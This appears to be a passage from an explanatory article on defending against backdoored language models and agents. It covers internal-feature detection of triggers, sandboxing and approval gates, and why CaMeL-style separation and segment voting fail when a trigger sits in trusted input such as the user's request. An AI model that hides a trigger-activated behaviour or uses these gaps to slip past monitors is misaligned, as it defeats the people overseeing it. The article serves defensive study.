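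A defender with access to the model's internals can look for signs that a trigger is active. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with a language-switching trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, though the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Finding those features required prompts that contained the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though their training examples didn't include the trigger. Those results come from controlled models, and searching for such signs can fail. In Gaperon-8B, tests of the middle layers still classified the text as English after the trigger had started the switch to French.

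### Limiting what a trigger can do

Hu and colleagues consider checking the agent's actions the more practical defence, because the harmful command has to appear whatever the trigger was. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. In their experiment, a rule against running scripts from unknown addresses would have blocked the payload.

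Defences that separate trusted from untrusted text protect less against planted triggers than against ordinary injections. In CaMeL, the planner never reads untrusted documents, so a rare string in an email can't reach it. But if the trigger is an ordinary string that appears in the user's own request, the planner does read it, and a backdoored planner could write the harmful step into its program. The only remaining defence would then be the policy that checks each tool call.

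Voting between segments has a similar weakness. A rare string in one review can still change only one vote in 100, but if the trigger is in the shop's own instruction, the model reads it with every review, so all 100 votes can change.
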